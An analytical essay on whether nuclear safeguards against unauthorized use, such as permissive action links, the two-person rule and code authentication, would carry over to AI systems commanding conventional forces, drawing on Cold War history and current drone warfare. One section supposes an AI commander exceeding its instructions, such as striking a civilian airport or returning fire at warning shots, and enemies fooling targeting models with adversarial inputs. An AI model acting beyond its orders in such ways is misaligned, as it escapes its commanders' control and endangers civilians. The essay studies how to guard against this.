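# Whether nuclear controls against unauthorized use would carry over to AI command of conventional forces

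## What negative control is and what an AI commander would do

Negative control means measures that stop anyone from using a weapon without proper authority, whether by accident, disobedience or theft. States with nuclear weapons have invested heavily in it, fitting coded locks, requiring two people to act together, and drilling crews in checking that an order is genuine. Some of these measures make a weapon slower or less certain to fire, and governments have at times accepted that drawback. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose targets for conventional (non-nuclear) weapons, and an AI system could come to direct much of a conventional war. Whether governments would guard that command as closely as they guard nuclear weapons depends on why they guard nuclear weapons.

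### Always and never

A nuclear weapon should always work when someone with proper authority orders its use, and should never go off otherwise. Peter Feaver gave the conflict between these demands its usual name, the always/never dilemma, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over the American arsenal. According to an article in War on the Rocks, most strategists think weapons must always work because deterrence depends on retaliation being certain, even after a surprise attack. The US Department of Defense, in its *Nuclear Matters Handbook* (2020), gives both jobs to a single command system, which must ensure authorized use "under all threats and scenarios" and prevent accidental or unauthorized use.

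Positive control consists of measures that serve "always", and negative control of measures that serve "never". Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), describes how each affects what happens when leaders lose contact with their forces. If a state has favoured negative control, its weapons fail safe, meaning that nothing fires without an order from the centre. If it has favoured positive control, they fail deadly, because the people holding them can still fire.

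Military texts use "positive control" in two nearly opposite senses. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) uses it in the sense just given, and describes how US Strategic Command quantifies part of it as the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and complete every step needed to commit a weapon. In the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command used the term for a rule that bomber crews flying towards their targets would turn back at a set point unless they received an order to continue, which is negative control in Feaver's terms.

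Predelegation, in which a leader gives a subordinate advance authority to use a weapon under stated conditions, shows how strengthening one kind of control can weaken the other. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) takes its title from American instructions that followed a May 1957 presidential authorization for the armed forces to fire nuclear weapons in certain emergencies when there was no time to reach the president. With predelegation, an enemy can no longer disarm the country by killing its leaders or cutting their telephone lines. But a commander who holds this authority must also have everything needed to issue a valid launch order, so he could make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone below him. A permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, would defeat the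 purpose of predelegation if only the president had the code. Better communications would ease this trade-off by keeping leaders in contact through an attack, though Feaver and Geers judge that a network able to survive every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, if it could be built at all.

### Who is able to fire

Feaver distinguished two broad ways of settling the dilemma. Under assertive control, political leaders keep both the decision to use the weapons and the physical means of using them. This favours "never" but leaves the force more exposed to an attack on its leadership. Under delegative control, military commanders lower down hold the weapons and can fire them, which favours "always" but relies on the commanders' good conduct.

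Thirty years later Feaver revised the scheme with Giles David Arceneaux, in a chapter of Narang and Sagan (2022), *The Fragile Balance of Terror*. They argue that every state that means to use its weapons must delegate at some point, because somebody at the bottom of the chain has to launch the missile. The useful question is whether it delegates in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in one. Narang makes the same argument and adds a distinction that matters a good deal for AI, between the ability to use a weapon and the authority to use it. The crew of a British missile submarine has everything it needs to launch, whatever its orders are. As far as outsiders can tell, Pakistan keeps its weapons under close central control in peacetime, but Narang expects that early in a war with India it would hand the ability to fire down the chain, for fear that its communications would not last.

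### Three ways to put AI into an air campaign

An air campaign against an enemy's airfields, fuel depots and air defences might use several thousand drones and missiles over a month. That scale is no longer unusual. Russia used roughly 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 alone, according to Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. AI could fill quite different roles in such a campaign.

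An AI commander could propose targets by sorting through satellite images and intercepted signals, and an officer would have to approve each strike before launch. This is called decision support, and it keeps a human in the loop. The United States has already used AI this way. According to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, which Task & Purpose reported in 2026, American forces used AI in sending over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in Iran within 96 hours. Military leaders insist that people made the final decisions, but the pace averaged one target about every three minutes, day and night, so it is fair to wonder how much thought went into each approval.

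Or the AI could be in the drone itself. An officer decides to send forty drones to look for air-defence radars in a particular valley, and once launched, each drone finds and strikes a radar by itself. That makes it an autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon's directive defines by its ability to "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Despite this definition, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what the term means. It is also unclear how many such weapons are in service. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a claim by one figure in the Ukrainian defence industry that ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and struck them with no human part in the final decision. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. Bondar and Mande think that nobody has yet fielded a drone that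 can do the whole job alone, and that Russia is the closest to doing so.

An AI commander would take over the officer's role. People would give it a mission, such as keeping the enemy's air force on the ground for ten days, and limits, such as staying out of the neighbouring country and hitting nothing within a kilometre of a hospital. It would then decide which drones and missiles attack which targets and when, without anyone approving individual strikes. The drones themselves might be quite simple. CSIS argues that the decision to kill lies in the software that commands the weapons, so a definition of killer robots that covers only the drones and missiles would leave that software out.

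Judging by CSIS's account, such a commander does not exist yet. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from many sensors into one picture and helps units keep track of each other's drones, but a human commander still makes the decision in a typical strike. Other projects are extending autonomy from individual drones to groups of them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026) reports on software that would let one operator command a swarm of American attack drones while the drones, in the company's words, "sense, decide, and act independently". The operator would be on the loop, able to watch and intervene but not required to approve each attack.

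A system can also cross these boundaries without anyone building anything new. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target, then crashes into it) may switch between human-authorized and AI-executed modes as the mission changes. Targeting software could switch in the same way. If the officer approves by pressing a button on a screen, a change of settings turns decision support into an AI commander.

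People could still set objectives and limits for the machines. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a study of how soldiers might work with military robots, applies mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. In its worked example, a human commander gives a ground robot an objective, an acceptable level of risk and a list of events it must report, and the robot decides the rest. Devitt (2023), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, considers whether people could use a contract drawn up beforehand to authorize machines to act when fighting is too fast for people to follow. This is close to predelegation, except that the authority goes to software instead of a general. Ability and authority would again differ, because an AI commander connected to five thousand weapons is able to fire all of them, however narrow its orders.

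### Four ways to an attack nobody ordered

Unauthorized use is an attack made without an order from someone with the authority to give it, or one that exceeds the limits of the order given. It can start with a malfunction, a disobedient human, an intruder, or an AI that goes beyond its instructions.

The malfunction to fear in a nuclear force is a fault that launches or detonates a weapon, but in the air campaign the AI is more likely to misidentify a target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Suppose such a model mistakes grain lorries for missile launchers. With decision support, an officer may catch the mistake. If he misses it and approves the strike, it is a terrible error, but someone with authority ordered it. Under an AI commander, nobody ordered that particular attack, and the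 same error could send every drone hunting launchers that night after lorries.

Human disobedience looks much the same in nuclear command and AI command of conventional forces, but its reach differs. In the nuclear case, an officer fires without orders. In the drone war between Ukraine and Russia, each small attack drone involves three to six people, according to CSIS, so a rogue crew can do only limited damage. An officer at an AI commander's console who quietly deleted hospitals from the list of forbidden targets could misdirect a large part of the force, and there would be few people further down who might notice and refuse.

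An intruder is someone outside the chain of command who gets the weapons to fire. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, explain that no system is perfectly secure, so designers try to make attacks harder. If arming a weapon takes two people, the attacker must corrupt two insiders instead of one. Designers can also reduce the number of points where an outsider can reach the system. Autonomy adds such points, because software that has to understand a battlefield needs many inputs. Delta takes in commercial satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through a chatbot, and an enemy could plant false information in any of these. An enemy might not need to break in if it can use what Avin and Amadae describe as "adversarial examples", inputs crafted so that a trained model reliably gets them wrong. A pattern painted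 on the roof of a school could, in principle, be one. Researchers had no robust remedy for such inputs when the paper was written.

The last possibility is that the AI commander does something its superiors had ruled out, or would have ruled out if they had thought of it, even though nothing has broken, everybody has obeyed, and no outsider has interfered. This has no real counterpart in a warhead, which makes no plans. An AI commander told to keep the enemy's air force on the ground might follow the aircraft to a civilian airport. Simmons-Edler and colleagues raise the case of a system on border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The nearest nuclear parallel is a general with predelegated authority who interprets the conditions on it loosely. Feaver and Geers noted that leaders must allow some latitude because they are writing conditions for situations they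 can barely imagine, yet they don't want to give latitude over nuclear weapons.

This also makes the definition less clear. A nuclear launch either has a valid order behind it or does not. When the order is a broad mission with a list of limits, people may disagree in good faith afterwards about whether it covered a given strike.

### Two norms that are easy to confuse

The nuclear taboo is the widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong or unthinkable. It is a norm against any use, while negative control serves the norm against unauthorized use. A president who orders a nuclear strike through the proper channels violates the taboo without breaching negative control.

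Pakistan shows that a state can have strong negative control and little interest in upholding the taboo against nuclear use. Narang and Sagan argue that states that rely on threatening to use nuclear weapons first, including Pakistan, have every incentive to weaken the taboo. Yet Narang describes Pakistan's peacetime control of its weapons as highly assertive. A government can want its enemies to believe it will use nuclear weapons and be equally determined to stop its own officers from using them without authorization.

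Attitudes to AI divide in the same way. One person may think a machine should never decide to kill, whatever its orders, while another may accept machines that kill only within their orders. The second person would want strong negative control over an AI commander and, with that in place, would be willing to send it to war. Public revulsion at killer robots is therefore weak evidence about how much negative control a military will want.

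### Testing whether the preference would transfer

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes nuclear arms control as its main guide to military AI, while conceding that no historical analogy fits perfectly. One of its reasons is that advances in military AI carry existential-level risks comparable to nuclear ones. That claim needs support for AI in command of conventional forces, because the argument that states will treat the two technologies alike since both are dangerous depends heavily on it.

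Feaver and Geers made a similar comparison more carefully when they asked whether governments should predelegate authority over cyber weapons. They found that cyber conflict shared three conditions that had pushed American leaders towards nuclear predelegation: attacks were fast, they were likely to come as a surprise, and the technology was so specialized that few people could handle it. But the source of a cyber attack was often harder to identify than that of a missile, and cyber attacks did not threaten the country's survival. Feaver and Geers concluded that cyber commanders should find it harder to get such authority than nuclear commanders had, and that any they did get would probably cover only defence.

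We can apply the same method to negative control by asking what produced the preference for it with nuclear weapons, and whether that cause is present when an AI commands conventional forces. In its directive on nuclear weapon safety, the Department of Defense lists its reasons for treating the weapons specially: their political and military importance, their destructive power, and the possible consequences of an accident or unauthorized act. Other possible causes are the weapons' distinctness, the nuclear taboo, the degree of trust in commanders, and the particular fears of political leaders.

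Speed also matters, but as a pressure against negative control, because it was part of what drove leaders to predelegate. If conventional battle is similarly fast but lacks the causes that favored negative control, militaries should be more willing to give up control than they were with nuclear weapons. But the absence of a nuclear cause removes only one reason to expect restraint. Militaries could still come to want tight control over AI commanders for a reason that didn't apply to nuclear weapons, such as software that exceeds its orders.

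## How nuclear weapons came to be locked, and which were not

The United States keeps some of its nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe for allied pilots to drop in a war. Nearly every measure of negative control applies to these bombs, partly because another country's pilots would drop them.

### From the vault to the aircraft

American troops hold the bomb in a vault, and the allied squadron has only the aircraft. This separate custody guards against disobedience, because a pilot who decided to start a war by himself would have no bomb to drop. It also guards against intruders, who would have to get into the vault. Governments have used custody to restrain their own armed forces too. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, recounts that President Truman kept control of the early American stockpile by not giving it to the military. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the weapons,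 and the armed forces took over the last of them only in 1967.

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or the equipment that arms it. Two qualified people must be present, each able to tell if the other is doing something wrong. This stops a single disobedient or deranged airman and makes it harder for an intruder to get inside help, but it offers no protection if both people are willing to break the rules.

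To make that less likely, the armed forces screen everyone who works with nuclear weapons. In the American system, now called the Personnel Reliability Program, supervisors and doctors watch for heavy drinking, drug use and signs of mental illness, and can take a person off nuclear duty at once. Background checks help identify people an enemy might have recruited or could blackmail, so screening addresses intruders as well as disobedience.

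None of these measures helps if the bomb itself malfunctions. To address that, engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, used environmental sensing devices. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, explains that these devices perform the final steps of arming, such as closing an electrical circuit. In a ballistic missile they do this during launch, so a warhead that falls off a lorry should stay unarmed.

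The permissive action link, or PAL, is meant to prevent unauthorized use by people who already have the weapon. A prototype from 1961 put a coded switch in the arming circuit, so deep inside the weapon that bypassing it would require taking the weapon apart. Two custodians would plug in a decoder and enter a four-digit code, of which each knew half. On later models, entering too many wrong codes or trying to cut around the lock disables the weapon until the factory rebuilds it. A good lock can therefore stop a whole unit that has mutinied, or an ally that has overrun the vault, provided they don't have the code. The protection thus depends heavily on who has the code.

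Finally, the crew checks that the order is genuine by comparing an authentication code in the message with one it already holds. This code is separate from the one that opens the lock. Authentication protects against an intruder who sends a convincing false order to an obedient crew.

All these codes take work to maintain. The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes for the Minuteman, the American land-based long-range missile, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. Airmen replace the launch codes every year, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this can take up to 20 hours.

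These measures address three of the four causes of unauthorized use, but not an AI that goes beyond its instructions. A nuclear crew has little to interpret, because its order normally selects an attack planned in advance. Even if the whole system were copied for an AI commander, it would still need a new measure to keep the AI within its instructions.

### The bases in Europe

Around 1960 the American bombs in Europe had much less protection. The United States had been sending weapons to its allies in NATO, the Western military alliance, and some hung fully armed under allied aircraft that were ready to take off at the first warning of a Soviet attack. American law forbade giving another country possession of a nuclear weapon, so an American guard stood beside each aircraft.

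Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, toured the bases in November and December 1960 with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The details are hazy, but in the best-known account they found a German pilot sitting in the cockpit of a loaded aircraft at a German airfield, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

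The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, later described its worries to General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He said that American custody was only a token and that, for practical purposes, the allies had the weapons. Some allied governments were unstable, and he feared spies, saboteurs and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". France worried him especially, since gunmen had just put bullets through President de Gaulle's car. He also thought that the armed forces were evading the law on possession, though most members of Congress believed that they were obeying it.

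Agnew's solution was to fit the weapons with locks. An Atomic Energy Commissioner had joined the tour, and the laboratories began work on the locks soon after the group returned. Kennedy took office in January 1961 and received the committee's report within weeks. According to the National Security Archive, he too wondered whether control of the weapons "actually conformed to law". He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped further shipments to allied forces until there were plans to fit locks. Kennedy had decided to resume the shipments by the time of the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) on 1 May.

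Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), usually known as National Security Action Memorandum 160 or NSAM 160. Attached to it was a memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock might do, in rising order of technical difficulty:

- stop a single "psychotic";
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
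- prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or a battle;
- keep the weapon from working for anyone who had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing measures already protected, at least partly, against use by a psychotic individual. In his view, the available lock would "certainly deter" unauthorized use by troops, but full protection against seizure would need a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it, which nobody had yet developed. He offered Kennedy five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, for about $3 million. Kennedy chose the largest, which cost about $23 million and covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including those in American hands and those for naval aircraft on carriers in European waters.

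Kennedy gave up some readiness for safety, since a locked weapon is useless if the code never arrives. But Wiesner pointed out that officers at any level of command could hold the code, even the American officer guarding the weapon, which would keep the force as ready as it already was. He also did not expect the lock to make the weapon less reliable. So Kennedy could buy the locks in 1962 and decide later how much speed to sacrifice.

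### The argument over American weapons

The Joint Chiefs had no objection to locks in principle. Lemnitzer told Holifield's committee that they served "a useful purpose in certain areas", by which he meant places where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. He was much less happy about locking weapons that never left American hands. He warned that "we can be disarmed in effect", because communications in a nuclear war would be tenuous, and if an explosion destroyed a headquarters, American troops might be left with weapons they couldn't use.

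Holifield largely agreed with him. His committee had raised the alarm and backed the lock, but he thought the administration had gone too far by ordering it for American ships, where it might cause delay for no benefit. He wanted protection against saboteurs and spies, and had no interest in what he called the "fail safe type of thing". He also had evidence that communications were poor. On one base, his party found that the only way to reach NATO's commander in Paris was by commercial and local telephone lines.

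A panel led by Earle Partridge, a retired Air Force general, had also judged the safeguards on American-held weapons adequate but recommended new steps to prevent seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces, according to a National Security Archive account reposted by OpEdNews.

Diplomacy was probably part of the reason Kennedy locked the American weapons as well. Holifield complained that officials from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon kept insisting on uniform treatment within NATO. When the government decided not to give two-stage weapons (hydrogen bombs) to allied alert units, it took them away from American alert units too. Locking only German or Turkish weapons would have openly shown distrust. But diplomacy can't be the whole explanation, because Wiesner's list included unauthorized use by "our own" forces.

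Officers could take negative control as an insult, even when it involved no foreigners and no codes. Around 1959, Sandia began adding environmental sensing devices to warheads bound for Europe, and some people called them "goofproofers" because they guarded against handling mistakes. According to a story told at the laboratory, someone in the Air Force replied that the service had no "goof-off" personnel. Sandia's design teams generally resented the devices too, because they saw the order to fit them as an intrusion on their right to design their own weapons. Some team leaders also found it awkward to explain to their military contacts why a safety fix was necessary.

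In March 1963 the National Security Council, in *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), put the locks for NATO among the government's most urgent projects. The armed forces still took years to install them. When Greece and Turkey came close to war in 1974, the defence secretary discovered that many of the smaller American weapons in the region had no PAL. It took two more years to fit PALs to all the weapons that were due to have them. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks.

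Much of the military eventually came to support the locks because they offered an advantage in war. Weapons concentrated in a few guarded stores are easy for an enemy to destroy. With locks, commanders could scatter them around the countryside in a crisis without losing control of them. Here negative control made the force more likely to survive, so it also helped the "always" side of the dilemma.

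### The Minuteman codes

NSAM 160 did not apply to long-range missiles in the United States. In August 1963, officials put off deciding whether to lock those missiles until they had a feasibility report, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Accounts differ on what happened next.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. He had served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and later founded Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons. When members of Congress asked the Pentagon about his claim, the military denied that anyone had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

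Blair (2015) answered by citing the Air Force's own manuals. Under the 1973 edition, crews were to keep the eight code wheels on the launch panel at 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist included a step for a crew member to turn the enabling switch, but none for dialling in a different number first. By March 1978 a new step required the crew to insert an unlock code. Blair also quoted the official history for 1977 of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. That year the command set out to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the code from them and sending it with the launch order instead.

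Blair was an activist with a point to make, but this evidence is hard to dismiss. The official history supports his main claim that before 1977 a crew could unlock its missiles without receiving anything from outside. The Air Force may have been speaking in a narrow sense, perhaps treating the zeros as a neutral setting rather than a code. Launching the missiles still required two officers to turn their keys.

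The military adopted this serious technical lock of its own accord, about fifteen years after the missiles entered service, and largely to save on staff. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer missile crews, to save money. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so it planned to let one officer sleep during a shift, which Blair says crews had already been doing for years. This meant relaxing the two-person rule, and taking the code out of the launch centre made up for that.

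### Submarines and the British exception

Throughout the Cold War, American missile submarines carried no PALs, and their crews needed no outside code to fire. The Navy relied on procedures that required several keys held by different people and the cooperation of most of the crew, who would hear the order over the loudspeakers. It began adding a control that depended on an outside code only in the late 1990s.

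The exemption had practical reasons. A submarine at sea is hard to capture and has no foreign pilots aboard. It is also hard to reach by radio. Extremely low frequency signals, which travel deep into seawater, carry about one bit a minute after error correction, and faster systems require the submarine to put an antenna near the surface. If an attack destroyed the transmitters, a submarine with locked missiles could not retaliate.

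The early locks went to the weapons that outsiders might seize, rather than to the most destructive ones. Some of the weapons that Kennedy ordered locked were artillery shells. Submarine weapons were not among the first to be locked, although a single submarine could destroy a great many cities.

Britain went further in trusting its crews. Arceneaux and Feaver, in their chapter for Narang and Sagan, write that the Royal Air Force had custody of complete bombs with no electronic controls and could prepare a nuclear strike without civilian direction. They also cite a 2007 BBC report that British bombs had been protected by bicycle locks. British submarines took over the deterrent in 1969, and their missiles have no technical lock. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" telling the captain what to do if he can no longer reach the government, and the letter stays in a safe on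 board.

Britain kept the same arrangements after the Soviet Union collapsed, so the Soviet threat does not seem to explain them. A plan to use the weapons early would be another reason to leave them unlocked, but Britain has no such plan. Arceneaux and Feaver put more weight on the military's long-standing influence over British nuclear policy. Before Britain had any bombs, a military-led committee arranged for the air force to have full custody of them, and the services later fought off proposals for PALs. Over time, habit alone may have kept the arrangements in place.

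### Regional nuclear powers

Arceneaux and Feaver compare Britain with the other states, besides the United States and the Soviet Union, that have built nuclear weapons. The table summarizes their findings as of 2022. Much of it is uncertain because governments keep these arrangements secret.

| State | Who holds the weapons in peacetime | Technical lock | When crews gain the ability to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
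| Britain | The navy, with complete missiles at sea | None | Always |
| France | The armed forces | Presidential code, but Cold War crews could apparently fire without it | Always, at least during the Cold War |
| China | Central stores, with warheads apart from missiles | Probable | Late in a crisis |
| Israel | Warheads probably apart from aircraft and land-based missiles; submarines unclear | Probable since the 1980s | Late in a crisis |
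| South Africa (until 1991) | Each bomb in two halves, in separate vaults | Mechanical | Late in a crisis |
| India | Historically apart from the missiles, but less so now | Probable | Late in a crisis |
| Pakistan | The military, with warheads apart from missiles | Simple code lock | Early in a crisis |
| North Korea | A committee of the ruling party | No evidence of one | Early in a crisis |

Several states have guarded against unauthorized use by keeping the parts of a weapon separate. In apartheid-era South Africa, the president had to send orders to two ministers, who passed codes down separate chains of command before anyone could assemble a bomb. In India, civilian scientists kept the nuclear cores until at least the mid-2000s. Separation is very effective at stopping a rogue officer, but it makes weapons slower to ready. India has been moving towards missiles sealed in canisters with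 their warheads already fitted, which weakens this control.

No single cause explains the pattern. A strong conventional enemy on the border seems to lead states to hand weapons out early, as in Pakistan, North Korea and Cold War France. Nuclear threats do so less reliably, since China and India both had nuclear-armed rivals and kept tight control. Fear of a coup can lead states to tighten control, and helps to explain the two vaults in South Africa. Yet France, which already had the bomb when its own generals attempted a coup in 1961, does not seem to have tightened control much afterwards.

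The role of the military is just as mixed. China and India keep their officers out of nuclear decisions and have tight control, while Britain gives its officers a large say and has loose control. But in Israel and South Africa, the military was powerful and civilians still kept tight control of the weapons. Pakistan fits least well with the view that negative control has to come from civilians. Its army runs the nuclear force in practice, and keeps the warheads apart from the missiles in peacetime because it worries about theft and unrest at home. The weapons also have locks, but technical teams at the bases can probably bypass them in a crisis.

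### The Minot flight

Rules also depend on people remembering that they are handling nuclear weapons. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber to be flown to Louisiana for disposal. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six had real nuclear ones. The people who moved, loaded and signed for the missiles did not make the checks that would have shown this. The bomber stood overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require. The next day it flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where it sat for hours before someone noticed the nuclear warheads. By then the Air Force had lost track of them for about a day and a half.

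For that day and a half, the protections of custody and the two-person rule had lapsed because everyone involved thought the missiles were harmless. There was no mutiny or intrusion, and nobody had armed the missiles or tried to use them.

The Air Force removed several commanders, including the head of the bomber wing at Minot, and disciplined dozens of airmen. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates also forced out the service's civilian secretary, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley. By then the Pentagon had learned that the Air Force had also mistakenly sent nuclear missile parts to Taiwan. A mix-up with ordinary missiles in which nobody was hurt would probably not have led to the removal of a service's top two leaders.

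Carelessness continued after the dismissals. Blair cites an official list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Most may have been minor, since the list includes incidents as small as mechanical faults, but some were deliberate violations of the safety rules.

### What the military wanted and what civilians imposed

The American military understood without civilian prompting that an unauthorized nuclear attack would be a disaster, and it was working on the problem before the committee toured Europe and before Kennedy took office. An Air Force group began reviewing the safety of nuclear weapon systems in 1957 and had finished about seventy studies by June 1960. That month the Pentagon extended the practice to the other services, in a directive that called for positive measures to prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching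 a weapon without proper authority. Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, had already written a report on accidental and unauthorized detonation, which The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* dates to October 1958.

The military was mostly willing to regulate how its own people behaved, but much more reluctant to accept a device that could leave them unable to fire. The push for the PAL came from a laboratory physicist, a congressional committee and the White House, and civilians kept up the pressure after 1962. Kennedy (1963) approved new procedures for nuclear safety rules that November and asked for a summary of those governing the locks. Officers accepted locks readily enough as a safeguard against foreigners, and later came to like them when they made it possible to disperse weapons or cut the number of crews. They generally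 managed to avoid locks that offered no such benefit, as on submarines.

Civilians were also inconsistent. Holifield's committee, which had started the push for locks, did not want them on American ships, and the presidents of the period allowed air-defence commanders to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies without asking first. Wellerstein notes that for roughly the first ten years of the nuclear age, it was not entirely obvious that political leaders should decide on nuclear use.

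An army that adopted an AI commander would therefore probably write rules for it and test it without much prompting, for the same reasons that the Air Force reviewed its bombers. It would be less likely to ask for a system that could not attack without a code from the capital, because it would fear, much as Lemnitzer did, being disarmed when communications failed. Political leaders would probably have to insist on such a lock. Officers might resist it less if they came to see the AI as the Joint Chiefs saw an allied pilot, as something that had control of their weapons but did not fully answer to them. If they saw the AI as part of their own force, the nuclear record suggests that they would oppose the lock.

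## Whether conventional weapons and AI command software can be locked

Conventional weapons would be harder to lock than nuclear warheads. Warheads are few and expensive, are kept in their own guarded stores, and are not needed for everyday fighting, so a lock on each is affordable and rarely gets in the way. If states lock them mainly for that reason, there is little cause to expect them to lock shells and drones.

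### Warheads, shells and drones

Russian forces in Ukraine fire about as many artillery rounds in a day as there are nuclear warheads in the world. The rate of fire comes from the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts*, and the warhead count is an annual estimate by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Only about a third of those warheads are on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and the rest are in storage or retired. Ukraine makes more drones than Russia makes shells, if President Zelensky's figure in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) is right. Zelensky wants to double drone production.

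| Weapon | Number | Use in war | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads, all countries | 12,187 in January 2026 | None since 1945 | SIPRI |
| Russian shells, mortar rounds and rockets | About 7 million made in 2025 | 10,000 to 15,000 a day | Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service |
| Ukrainian drones | 10 million made a year | Hundreds of thousands a month | Struck-Feshchenko; CSIS |

An older Russian 152 mm shell costs the state less than about €1,050. A €100 lock would add roughly a tenth to that price, and fitting one to every round Russia made in 2025 would cost €700 million. Gun crews would have to unlock a round about every seven seconds, day and night.

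Some conventional missiles, however, are about as scarce as nuclear warheads. The United States has 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, according to SIPRI (2026). Before its 2026 war with Iran, it had a little over 3,100 Tomahawk cruise missiles and 2,330 Patriot interceptors of the latest type. Small Wars Journal prices them at $2.6 million and $3.9 million each, respectively, so a lock would add little to the price of either. Yet neither missile has any publicly known equivalent of the permissive action link.

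For weapons like these, frequency of use matters more than price. American forces fired over 1,000 Tomahawks and over 1,100 JASSM air-launched cruise missiles in the 39-day campaign, according to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. A lock that jammed one time in a hundred would have spoiled about twenty of those launches. Nobody has ever had to open a permissive action link in combat, so a nuclear force can tolerate a small risk of failure that a navy at war would notice within days.

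### Shoulder-fired missiles

Governments have seriously tried to put locks on one conventional weapon, the shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, also called a man-portable air-defence system (MANPADS). One person can carry it, and it can bring down an airliner. More than 20 states have made about a million of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance*. They are also very hard to recover. The United States gave several hundred Stinger missiles to the Afghan resistance in the 1980s and later offered $100,000 or more for each one returned. It recovered only a few dozen, according to the Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015).

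In 2003 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their arms export controls, agreed to put "launch control features" into newly designed missiles as the technology became available, provided they did not make the weapon less effective for its legal user. That condition settled the always/never dilemma in favour of "always" before anyone had designed a lock. In 2015 the Small Arms Survey found no missile with a secure launch control feature. Most producing countries had not introduced a new model since the pledge, so it had hardly begun to apply to them.

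A lock is awkward to build into a Stinger missile, mainly because the weapon has to work so fast. Its battery lasts 45 seconds once started, and the army trains soldiers to activate the missile, track the aircraft and fire within ten seconds. A lock that used satellite navigation to check that the missile was in a permitted country could need fifteen minutes to find its position from a cold start. Keeping the receiver ready would take a second battery, but the missile is meant to be stored for years with almost no maintenance.

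The Small Arms Survey found more promising designs. Stinger operators can wear a belt unit that checks whether an approaching aircraft is friendly, and the unit is already taken back to headquarters every few days for new codes. The missile's permission to fire could be renewed at the same time. But a Stinger can fire without the unit attached, and to prevent that, the manufacturer would have to rework the electronics in the weapon's handle.

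Managing the codes might be harder than building the lock. For its nuclear weapons, the United States developed fourteen software and hardware tools for a code system introduced around 1995. An army would need comparable tools for small teams scattered across a front, and would have to guard the codes well, since a thief who took both a missile and its code would have a working weapon. Thieves might also get around the lock. Militants have revived old missiles with homemade batteries, so a cheap design that relies on the original battery expiring would not stop them.

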